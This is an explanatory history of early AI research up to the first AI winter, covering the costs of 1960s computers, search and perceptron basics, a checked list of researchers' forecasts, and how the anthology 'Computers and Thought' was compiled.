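# The first AI winter and the boom before it, with the 1963 anthology "Computers and Thought"

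## The usual story of the first AI winter and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in artificial intelligence (AI) research. AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking. Histories of the field usually count two winters, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second beginning in the late 1980s. The first winter followed almost two decades in which a small group of researchers, most of them American, wrote the first programs that proved theorems, played board games and answered questions.

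The usual story begins in the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where a handful of scientists met for a workshop on thinking machines. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) listed using language, forming abstractions and self-improvement among the problems to study, and thought that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of them in a summer. Confidence and funding both grew in the 1960s. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates the change in the scale of AI research to 1962, when ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, opened an office for computing and turned a few small AI projects into large ones.

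Two critical reports followed, an American one on machine translation in 1966 and a British one on AI in general in 1973. In the usual story, researchers had promised too much for too long, and by about 1974 the funders had lost patience. According to an account in the online history magazine Technology's Stories, ARPA "sobered up" when the 1970s began without the promised machines, and started to cut funding. The field recovered around 1980 with expert systems, which companies were willing to buy. These programs apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task.

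In his Communications of the ACM article *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, the historian Thomas Haigh denies that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, and writers later applied it to the 1970s.

### What a computer was in 1960

Funding decisions matter so much in this story because AI research needed computers, and in 1960 hardly anyone could afford one. *A third survey of domestic electronic digital computing systems* (1961), from the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL), catalogued the machines then in use in the United States. One of them was the IBM 704, a vacuum-tube computer that the first AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used.

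According to BRL's *IBM 704* entry (1961), the machine's main memory held at most 32,768 "words" of 36 binary digits each, or about 147,000 bytes, a small fraction of the size of one photograph on a present-day phone. Each binary digit needed its own tiny magnetic ring, so a full memory contained over a million rings. An addition took 24 millionths of a second, or about 42,000 additions a second, and a multiplication took ten times as long. The basic set of cabinets at one air force site weighed 30,720 pounds (14 tonnes), and most sites had to install a false floor and heavy air conditioning before the machine arrived. A typical system cost at least $1,994,000 to buy or at least $44,000 a month to rent. The largest memory unit alone cost $1,040,000. The Rockefeller Foundation's $7,500 grant for the Dartmouth workshop would have rented a typical 704 for about five days.

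Most of the users in the entry were military bases, aircraft and missile makers, government laboratories and oil companies. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, kept its 704 in an underground control centre and used it for target analysis, among other things. The National Security Agency said it used its machine for "mathematical calculations". Few of the users were universities, though Michigan, Ohio State and Berkeley each had a 704.

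Machines improved quickly. IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959) described a successor that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes and could do 208,330 additions a second, five times the 704's rate. It was still expensive. In *The Birth of Time-Shared Computing*, a 1985 talk, Fano, an MIT engineer who had lived through the period, said that its memory rented for $17,000 a month and its instruction processor for about the same, and that the whole machine was less powerful than a personal computer of 1985. The IBM 650 was cheaper. According to the Computer History Museum, it rented for less than $4,000 a month, and IBM made nearly 2,000 of them. But the 650 kept its main memory on a rotating magnetic drum, which was slow. On the 704, fetching a word from the drum took a thousand times as long as fetching it from the magnetic rings.

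Researchers at a university with a large computer had to submit their programs and wait for the results. At MIT, as Fano described the routine, users punched their programs on cards, handed them over a counter, and came back for the printout a day or two later, so a misplaced comma could delay the work by that long. MIT had its IBM 704 only because IBM had installed it for free in 1956, on condition that MIT put up a building and share the machine. MIT got one shift a day, and the other colleges of New England got another. AI programs were hard to accommodate under this arrangement because they used a great deal of memory. In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, proposed that many users share one computer at the same time. Fano recalled that part of the motive was to justify buying a large memory, which others could use when the AI work did not need it.

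So the field needed rich sponsors, and in 1950s America most of the rich sponsors of computing were military. BRL's *Analysis and Trends* (1961) explains that the Defense Department had paid for the development of electronic computers because it could not wait for commercial demand to produce them. American spending on computing equipment rose from $10 million a year in 1953 to over $1 billion by 1961, and AI accounted for very little of it. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the field was also vulnerable to changes of mind at government agencies because a few well-connected laboratories did most of the early work and because, for decades, it produced little that a business would pay for. Haigh thinks the lack of commercial products may have mattered most.

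In 1955, McCarthy and other founders of the field wrote that the major obstacle to imitating the higher functions of the brain was "our inability to write programs" that took full advantage of existing machines, though they conceded that those machines might also be too slow and too small.

### Symbols, search and networks

Newell, Simon, Minsky and McCarthy wanted to write programs that manipulate symbols, such as logical formulas, by rules that people have written. People now call this approach symbolic AI. Suppose a program stores two facts, PARENT(Ann, Ben) and PARENT(Ben, Cal), and one rule: if PARENT(x, y) and PARENT(y, z), then GRANDPARENT(x, z). The program can match the facts to the rule by substituting Ann, Ben and Cal for x, y and z, and then add GRANDPARENT(Ann, Cal) to its store without any other information about families.

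With more facts and more rules, a program usually has several things it could do next, and most of them lead nowhere useful. A search tree is the branching set of step sequences that it could try from a starting point. Take a small puzzle: turn CBA into ABC by swapping neighbouring letters. At every step there are two possible moves, swapping the first pair or swapping the last pair, and three swaps are enough. The whole tree, three moves deep, looks like this:

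```
CBA  (start)
├─ first pair → BCA
│   ├─ first pair → CBA  (back at the start)
│   │   ├─ first pair → BCA
│   │   └─ last pair  → CAB
│   └─ last pair  → BAC
│       ├─ first pair → ABC  (solved)
│       └─ last pair  → BCA
└─ last pair  → CAB
    ├─ first pair → ACB
    │   ├─ first pair → CAB
    │   └─ last pair  → ABC  (solved)
    └─ last pair  → CBA  (back at the start)
        ├─ first pair → BCA
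        └─ last pair  → CAB
```

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences of three moves, and two of them solve the puzzle. A program can try all eight. In general, with *b* choices at each step and a solution *d* steps away, there are *b* to the power *d* sequences, which quickly becomes too many to try. The table shows this growth as the string of letters to be reversed gets longer. The times assume, generously, that the computer can generate and check a whole sequence in the time it needs for one addition.

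| Letters | Choices per step | Swaps needed | Sequences | Time on an IBM 704 | Time on an IBM 7090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | under a thousandth of a second | under a thousandth of a second |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 5 | 15 | about 30.5 billion | 8.5 days | 1.7 days |
| 7 | 6 | 21 | about 22 million billion | 16,700 years | 3,300 years |

The name for this growth is combinatorial explosion. A machine five times as fast hardly helps: it turns one hopeless figure into another.

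A program can shorten the search by keeping a list of the arrangements it has already seen and skipping the repeats, since many branches of the tree lead back to the same arrangements. For seven letters, the list has at most 5,040 entries. But eight letters have 40,320 arrangements, and at one arrangement per word of memory, that is more than the largest memory of a 704 could hold.

The other way out is to avoid looking at most of the tree. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a program towards promising options without guaranteeing a solution; the National Research Council calls heuristics "efficient but fallible". For the letter puzzle one might tell the program to prefer whichever swap puts more letters in their final places. One move from the end this works perfectly: from BAC, it picks ABC at once. At the start it is no use at all. CBA already has its B in the right place, and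 both of the possible first swaps move the B, so a program that refused to lose ground would never begin. (For this particular puzzle there is a rule that always works, which is to swap any neighbours that are out of alphabetical order. That makes it an algorithm for the job, and no searching is needed. Early AI researchers were after problems for which nobody had such a rule.)

The letter puzzle is also a toy problem, a small, tidy task on which a method works, chosen in the hope that the method will extend to real tasks. The puzzle could represent a railway yard, where a crew has to put wagons in order. In a real yard the wagons differ in length, some arrive late, and a siding may be full. Only trying the method there would show whether it still works.

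Neural networks come from a different tradition. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. In the perceptron, an early trainable network, a unit switches on if this sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single unit has to sound an alarm only when two keys are both turned. Each turned key counts as 1, the threshold is 1.5, and the weights start at 1 and 0.2. With both keys turned, the sum is 1.2, so the alarm wrongly stays silent. A fixed training procedure then raises both weights a little, say by 0.25. Now the two keys together give 1.7 and the alarm sounds, while either key alone still falls short. The unit has learned this by being corrected on examples, without anyone writing a rule about keys. Haigh points out that all four of the AI researchers who won early Turing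 Awards, the highest honour in computer science, preferred the symbolic approach.

### People, institutions and dates

Those four were Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and McCarthy. Newell was a mathematician, and Simon had trained in political science and economics. They began working together at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served the US Air Force, and continued at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. Minsky and McCarthy started the AI group at MIT in the late 1950s. Minsky stayed there when McCarthy left in 1963 to set up a laboratory at Stanford. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron at Cornell with money from the US Navy. Donald Michie ran the leading British laboratory, at Edinburgh.

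ARPA, which became DARPA in the 1970s, was the main funder of American AI from the early 1960s. In Britain, the Science Research Council (SRC), the public body that funded university science, commissioned the 1973 report.

The main events, in order:

- **1950:** Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories publishes two papers on chess by computer. Alan Turing publishes "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", with its proposal to judge a machine by its typed conversation.
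- **1954:** IBM and Georgetown University demonstrate machine translation from Russian.
- **1956:** The Dartmouth workshop meets. Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer Clifford Shaw have a theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist.
- **1957:** Newell and Simon first run their General Problem Solver.
- **1958:** Rosenblatt publishes the perceptron.
- **1962:** ARPA opens its Information Processing Techniques Office.
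- **1963:** The anthology *Computers and Thought* appears.
- **1965:** Work begins at Stanford on DENDRAL, an early expert system for chemistry.
- **1966:** The ALPAC committee reports on machine translation.
- **1969:** Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of such networks. The US Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment, which ties military research money to military purposes.
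- **1971:** ARPA starts a five-year programme on understanding speech.
- **1973:** James Lighthill's report for the SRC appears.
- **1974:** The first AI winter begins, on the usual dating.
- **1976:** DARPA ends the speech programme without the planned second phase.
- **1979:** American researchers found their own national association for AI.
- **1980:** The winter ends, on the usual dating, as expert systems begin to attract business.
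- **1983:** Britain launches the Alvey programme for computing research. DARPA begins the ten-year effort that Roland and Shiman (2002) chronicle in *Strategic Computing*.

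## What early researchers predicted, 1950–1970, and how the forecasts turned out

The charge that AI researchers promised too much rests on about a dozen published forecasts. Most include a date, so readers can check them. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the original sources for many of them. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and thinks later writers have exaggerated some of the best-known quotations.

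### Turing's fifty years and the Dartmouth summer

Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is the person. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. That memory was some 850 times the largest available on an IBM 704. Turing also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He saw no harm in publishing such conjectures as long as nobody mistook them for proved facts.

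No program met the five-minute standard by 2000. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had fooled a third of the judges, just enough to meet it, though critics complained that the pose excused its bad English and its ignorance. The clear successes came with large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on enormous quantities of it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then picked the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of games, far below the 70% Turing had predicted as the upper limit. Participants picked ELIZA, a simple conversation program from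 the 1960s, in 23% of its games, seven points short of the 30% needed to meet Turing's standard.

Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, disputes that language models have passed the test. With no time limit, only one participant mistook the model for a person, and participants took more than five minutes to decide. This is a good objection to the claim that models have passed, but it has little bearing on Turing's forecast, which specified five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 per cent figure was part of his prediction about the year 2000, not his criterion for thinking.

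Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early, a small error compared with those of the forecasts that follow. His memory estimate was much further off. LLaMa-3.1, one of the models that Jones and Bergen tested, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the memory he allowed.

The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 was more modest than its reputation suggests. It gave no date for a thinking machine, and its only forecast with a deadline was a "significant advance" on one or more problems in two months. McCarthy and colleagues started from the conjecture that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their seven topics ranged from language and "neuron nets" to the role of randomness in creative thought. McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer seminar of about ten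 people. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, was unsure there would be money for so visionary a project.

The 1956 Dartmouth workshop did not produce much of an advance. Participants came and went and mostly pursued their own projects, and Newell and Simon had brought the most impressive program there, the Logic Theorist, with them. Half a century later, McCarthy said the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Dartmouth as one of five case studies, and concludes from them that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models predict better than expert judgement.

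### Simon and Newell's four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to the running of factories and military operations. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published it as joint work. They argued that operations research had so far handled only problems that one can state in numbers and solve by a known calculation. Most of an executive's decisions are of another kind, and heuristic programs were beginning to cope with that kind too. Within ten years, they predicted:

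1. a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
2. a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length, including the limited evidence for these claims. One program could tell an O from an A. The Logic Theorist proved theorems, another program played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several others could play rudimentary chess, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint that a competent judge had found interesting. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

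None of the four predictions came true by November 1967. In 1974 the best chess programs had tournament ratings of about 1750, below the 2200 required for master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, so the chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten.

The theorem is harder to date, because people disagree about what counts. In 1966, before the deadline, mathematicians working interactively with a program called SAM settled an open question in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. But the result was small, and a person had to notice that an intermediate formula answered the question. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which is certainly important, but they planned the proof and the machine worked through the cases. William McCune's program EQP is a better candidate.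 In 1996 it found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, which algebraists had been stuck on since the 1930s, though few people outside their field had heard of it.

The proofs of 2026 leave much less to argue about. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). The theorem limits how much a quantum computer can gain over an ordinary one on most random inputs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that the proof has a certificate from the proof checker Lean and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was resolved in the same month, also with AI. On a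 fair reading, Simon and Newell's prediction had come true by November 2026, 59 years late. They spoke of a machine that would "discover" its theorem as well as prove it, and people had stated both conjectures first, but rejecting the prediction on that ground seems too strict.

The music prediction never had a proper test because nobody said which critics had to agree. No computer composition had won that acceptance by 1967. David Cope's program EMI, begun in the 1980s, later imitated Bach well enough to fool some audiences, but the prediction was about critics. Computer models are common in the study of memory, perception and reasoning, but most psychological theories in 2026 are still expressed as statements about people rather than as computer programs.

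When the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon in 1998 for the source of the chess prediction, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons, adding, "Some people never seem to learn" (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He has a point if the predictions are read as a list of things computers would eventually do. But they came with a ten-year deadline, which would surely have mattered to a funder in 1957.

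### Forecasts of machines as capable as people

In July 1958, the US Navy demonstrated Rosenblatt's perceptron, simulated on an IBM 704. After fifty attempts, the program could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *New Navy Device Learns By Doing* (New York Times, July 1958) reported that the Navy expected the machine to grow into one that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". The Navy expected a first version, able to read and write, to take about a year and cost $100,000. By 1960, Rosenblatt's group had a working machine that learned to sort simple images such as letters of the alphabet, but it could not read or write in any ordinary sense.

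The British mathematician and former codebreaker I. J. Good kept revising his estimates. In 1959, as Muehlhauser recounts, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant sometime between about 1972 and 1989. He thought such a machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In 1962 he predicted that the machine would arrive in 1978 and cost around $500 million. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given in 1962.

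Simon's 1960 predictions are among the most quoted. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, cites his claim that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". Simon also thought that machines would match the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities within a decade, and wrote that within twenty years they would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

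Muehlhauser doubts that this last sentence meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could keep it even over machines that beat them at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still does better to hire a secretary and operate. Simon's wording about "any work" is also plain. In the longer passage Muehlhauser quotes, Simon expected people to keep their advantage longest in handling rough, irregular surroundings and in some face-to-face services, while machines took over more of the thinking. He had the dates badly wrong, but the order looks about right in 2026, when AI writes software and proves theorems while people still do the plumbing.

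Minsky, then 33, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us" in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. By 1967 he was more confident. He was convinced that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that means 1992 to 1997, and no machine of the 1990s came close.

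### The *Life* magazine quotation

Minsky denied making the most extreme forecast of the period. It appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that it would reach genius level a few months later. Darrach added that other researchers thought this a little wishful and said they would need fifteen years.

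There are good reasons to distrust the quotation. According to Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Darrach described following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour while it searched for a block and then fetched a ramp to reach it. But Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, told McCorduck that the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser, who collected these objections, could not find Minsky's rebuttal, and he notes that Minsky's later account of his 1970 beliefs may be faulty.

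Minsky's published forecast of 1967 allowed a whole generation, and it seems unlikely that three years of work with robots like Shakey had persuaded him to cut that to eight years or less. Nobody disputes that he wrote the 1967 forecast, which is bold enough on its own. The *Life* quotation should not count as evidence of what researchers believed, only of what several million readers were told.

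| Forecast | Deadline | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed; disputed success in 2014, clear success by 2025 |
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955: significant advance on at least one problem | Summer 1956 | Largely missed; the Logic Theorist was mostly earlier work |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer as chess champion | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue won in 1997 |
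| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; disputed cases in 1966, 1976 and 1996, clear cases in 2026 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music that critics value | 1967 | Missed; no agreed test since |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Missed, and still untrue |
| US Navy on the perceptron, 1958: machine that reads and writes | About 1959 | Missed; language models do both |
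| Simon, 1960: the brain's problem-solving abilities | 1970 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960: any human work, including all functions in organizations | 1980 to 1985 | Missed; AI does much office work but not all of it |
| Good, 1962: machines that design better machines, leading to an "explosion" | 1978 | Missed; AI now does a growing share of AI research, with people still directing it |
| Minsky, 1967: artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | About 1992 to 1997 | Missed; much nearer the truth in 2026 |
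| *Life*, 1970, attributed to Minsky: average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed; Minsky denied saying it |

Every deadline in the table passed without the promised result, and all the clear successes came decades late.

### How typical the famous forecasts were

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, was more careful. In a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, he described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky thought it possible, but doubtful, that even an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. He was ready to bet that it could one day read handwriting faster than people do. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

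Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but he sided more with Pierce. He suspected that pattern recognition and language translation would need a new type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single component had an easily described job. Today's neural networks fit that description rather well, although they run on digital machines. In 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, and he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

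J. C. R. Licklider, soon to be the first head of ARPA's computing office, wanted people and computers to work as partners. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned that this left perhaps fifteen years for the partnership, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

McCarthy seems to have changed his mind about how long it would take to build an intelligent machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1974 McCarthy thought nobody could estimate the date, because the goal almost certainly required conceptual breakthroughs that had not yet happened. He compared discussing what such machines would mean for society to writing a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch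 rabbits. In 1977 he told a reporter that it would take between five and 500 years.

Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference at Lake Como where McCarthy, Michie and others discussed the social effects of machine intelligence. The participants predicted risks but put off acting on them until the technology was more capable. Powell argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was "too early" to speculate.

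Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of when human-level machines might arrive, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write on the subject. The best evidence about researchers who published no forecast is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Michie reported the poll, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran it. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

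Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the poll's median answer, fifty years, was longer than the median in almost all later surveys. The largest collection of old forecasts then available had only eleven others from before 1980, all public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than private opinion. So by 1972 Simon and Minsky were probably much more optimistic than their colleagues. The poll doesn't show what those colleagues thought in 1960, before a decade of slow progress. It also offered only about five possible answers, so someone who thought 35 years likely may have chosen fifty.

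The first statistical study of AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), began with a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. The dates varied widely, often by fifty years. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, contrary to a joke in the field that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The data gave more support to another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. About a third of the predictions by supposed experts lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by supposed non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

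Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly concluded that experts predict no differently from anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, the *Life* journalist Darrach was counted as an expert, and Good was counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 27% of the predictions by AI researchers lay 10 to 25 years ahead, against 47% for futurists and 54% for people working specifically on general-purpose AI. The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years is therefore real, but weaker among ordinary AI researchers.

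These statistics are of little use for the period before the first winter. Muehlhauser sorted a later version of the collection, with 65 individual forecasts, and found that only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a lopsided sample.

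Muehlhauser considered whether an analyst for a major funder such as ARPA could have seen through the optimism in the 1960s. He thinks that if he had been that analyst and studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce instead.

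## How "Computers and Thought" was put together and what it claimed

Feigenbaum and Feldman's *Computers and Thought* (1963) is an anthology of twenty papers, most of them about programs that played games, proved theorems, answered questions or imitated human thinking. There were almost no other books on AI at the time and no textbook, as History of Information's *Feigenbaum & Feldman Issue "Computers and Thought," the First Anthology on Artificial Intelligence* explains, so the anthology became the textbook by default. It is therefore better evidence than any speech for what newcomers to the field learned, though the papers were chosen by two young men from one school of thought.

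### Two business professors and a scattered literature

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had both earned doctorates under Herbert Simon at Carnegie, and by 1960 they were teaching in the business school of the University of California, Berkeley. A business school was a reasonable place to work on AI, because Simon had come to the subject by studying how managers make decisions, and hardly any university had a computer science department yet.

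The papers the editors wanted were scattered across many publications. Turing's essay had appeared in *Mind*, a philosophy journal, and Arthur Samuel's study of a checkers program in IBM's research journal. Others were in the proceedings of a computer conference, a radio engineers' journal, a symposium on bionics (engineering that borrows from living things) and a German volume on learning machines. Some of the writers had written only because they owed a paper to a journal or conference, without thinking about who would read it. Pamela McCorduck, an English student who worked for the two editors, searched the small science and engineering libraries on the Berkeley campus for the papers. She then cut, pasted and typed them into a manuscript, mostly in the evenings. McCorduck later wrote the history of AI in which Bert Raphael gave his side of the *Life* magazine affair.

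Prentice-Hall seemed the natural publisher because it had a series of books on computing. But Simon, the series' consulting editor, told the firm to turn down his former students' book because he thought it would not sell. McGraw-Hill gladly took it instead. Simon, whose failed forecasts had usually been too optimistic, laughed at himself for years afterwards about this one.

Simon had much more influence on the contents. Nine of the twenty papers came from him or people connected to him. He and Newell co-wrote three, two of them with Clifford Shaw. Feigenbaum and Feldman contributed one each, and three more came from other young researchers who had trained at Carnegie. Paul Armer, who wrote the essay on attitudes to thinking machines, ran the computing department at RAND, where Newell and Simon had begun. Four other papers came from MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory, and three from IBM. The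 book includes Minsky but not the other three men who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester. It also has nothing by Rosenblatt.

### What went in and what stayed out

The book has four parts of very unequal size.

| Part | Papers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Artificial intelligence | 12 | Turing's essay; programs for chess, checkers, logic, geometry, calculus, factory assembly lines, answering questions and recognising patterns |
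| 2. Simulation of cognitive processes | 6 | Programs meant to reproduce how people solve problems, memorise syllables, form concepts, guess, invest and deal with each other |
| 3. Survey of approaches and attitudes | 2 | Armer on attitudes to intelligent machines; Minsky's "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" |
| 4. Bibliography | – | Minsky's guide to the literature, indexed by subject keywords |

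A program in the first part succeeds if it solves the problem by any means, while one in the second must solve it as a person would, with similar steps and preferably similar mistakes, because its purpose is to test a theory of the mind. Newell and Simon's prediction that psychological theories would become programs suggests that they cared a great deal about the second kind.

Minsky's bibliography, first published in 1961, let readers look up a topic and find the papers on it. This was unusual at the time, and Minsky later suggested that the bibliography "may have been the first" of its kind. Because the literature was so scattered, it may have been as useful to a graduate student as any of the papers in the anthology.

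Feigenbaum and Feldman chose papers that reported results over ones that speculated. This suited a subject that many people had opinions about but few had written programs for. They made exceptions for Turing's essay, which reports no program, and Armer's, which is about attitudes toward intelligent machines. Their preference for results helps explain some of the gaps, such as McCarthy's best-known AI paper of the 1950s, which proposed a program with common sense that nobody had built.

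The largest gap in the anthology is work on neural networks, which the editors called neural cybernetics. They gave two reasons for preferring programs that work at the level of goals, rules and symbols. First, they argued that getting intelligent behaviour from a machine was hard enough without starting from scratch, so a programmer should build in as much complex processing as anyone understood. Second, they thought the symbolic approach had produced results, while those of neural cybernetics were "barely discernible".

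This was harsh but defensible in 1963. Rosenblatt's machine could sort simple images, but nothing in neural cybernetics compared with a program that solved calculus problems from a first-year university course. The argument about starting from scratch looks much weaker now. It depends on people knowing enough about how they think to write it down, and they turned out to know very little about how they see or understand a sentence. The most capable programs of 2026 are neural networks that start with random weights and learn from examples. Still, Feigenbaum and Feldman did not object to learning itself. Their book covers Samuel's program, which improved its play by adjusting the weights in a formula, and another program that invents and discards its own tests for recognising shapes.

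Machine translation is also absent. It had developed separately, with its own conferences and government funding, although it was an attempt at artificial intelligence by any ordinary definition. The omission matters for later arguments about the winter because the first big funding cut, in 1966, affected translation but not most of the researchers in the anthology. The editors also left out the social implications of intelligent machines, because people had many opinions on the subject but no results to print. The anthology has nothing about robots either, although a graduate student at MIT had connected a mechanical hand to a computer by 1961.

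### The editors' case that machines could think

Feigenbaum and Feldman opened the first part by asking whether a computing machine can think, and set out three answers. The first is no, because thinking is by definition something only people do. The second is also no, because thinking has some mysterious essence. The third is yes, if the question is to be settled by experiment and observation, comparing what machines do with what people do when we say they are thinking. The editors rejected both negative answers as "unscientifically dogmatic".

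Much of this introduction appears in *Can Computers Think?* (1977), which Creative Computing, a magazine for computer hobbyists, put together from the introduction and Armer's essay. The introduction defines the goal of AI research as building programs whose behaviour we would call intelligent if we saw it in people. This definition leaves open how the programs work inside. The introduction also warns that someone can think such machines possible without believing that machines with human abilities exist, or even "that they will exist in the near future".

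The longest discussion in the introduction is of the objection that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. The reply comes from a "well-known researcher", in fact Simon, who accepted the statement as "indubitably true" but denied that anything interesting follows from it. On this view, people also run on a program, which they are born with and which changes with experience. If a computer ever learns or creates, it will do so because of a program that responds to its surroundings, checks its own progress and corrects its own failures.

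Some people also concluded from the same objection that no program can be cleverer than the person who wrote it. The introduction answers that a person can write down general rules without foreseeing what they lead to after millions of operations. Samuel knew every rule in his checkers program, and it still learned to play better than he did.

This reply is good and still works. It rebuts an argument that intelligent machines are impossible, but it gives no reason to think that anybody knows how to write the program Simon describes. The editors did not keep these two issues separate in their best-known passage. They admitted that existing programs were at the low end of the scale of intelligence, asked whether there was any reason to suppose that machines would never reach the human level, and answered "None whatever". They wrote that nobody had offered a proof, or even a piece of evidence,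 of an "insurmountable hurdle".

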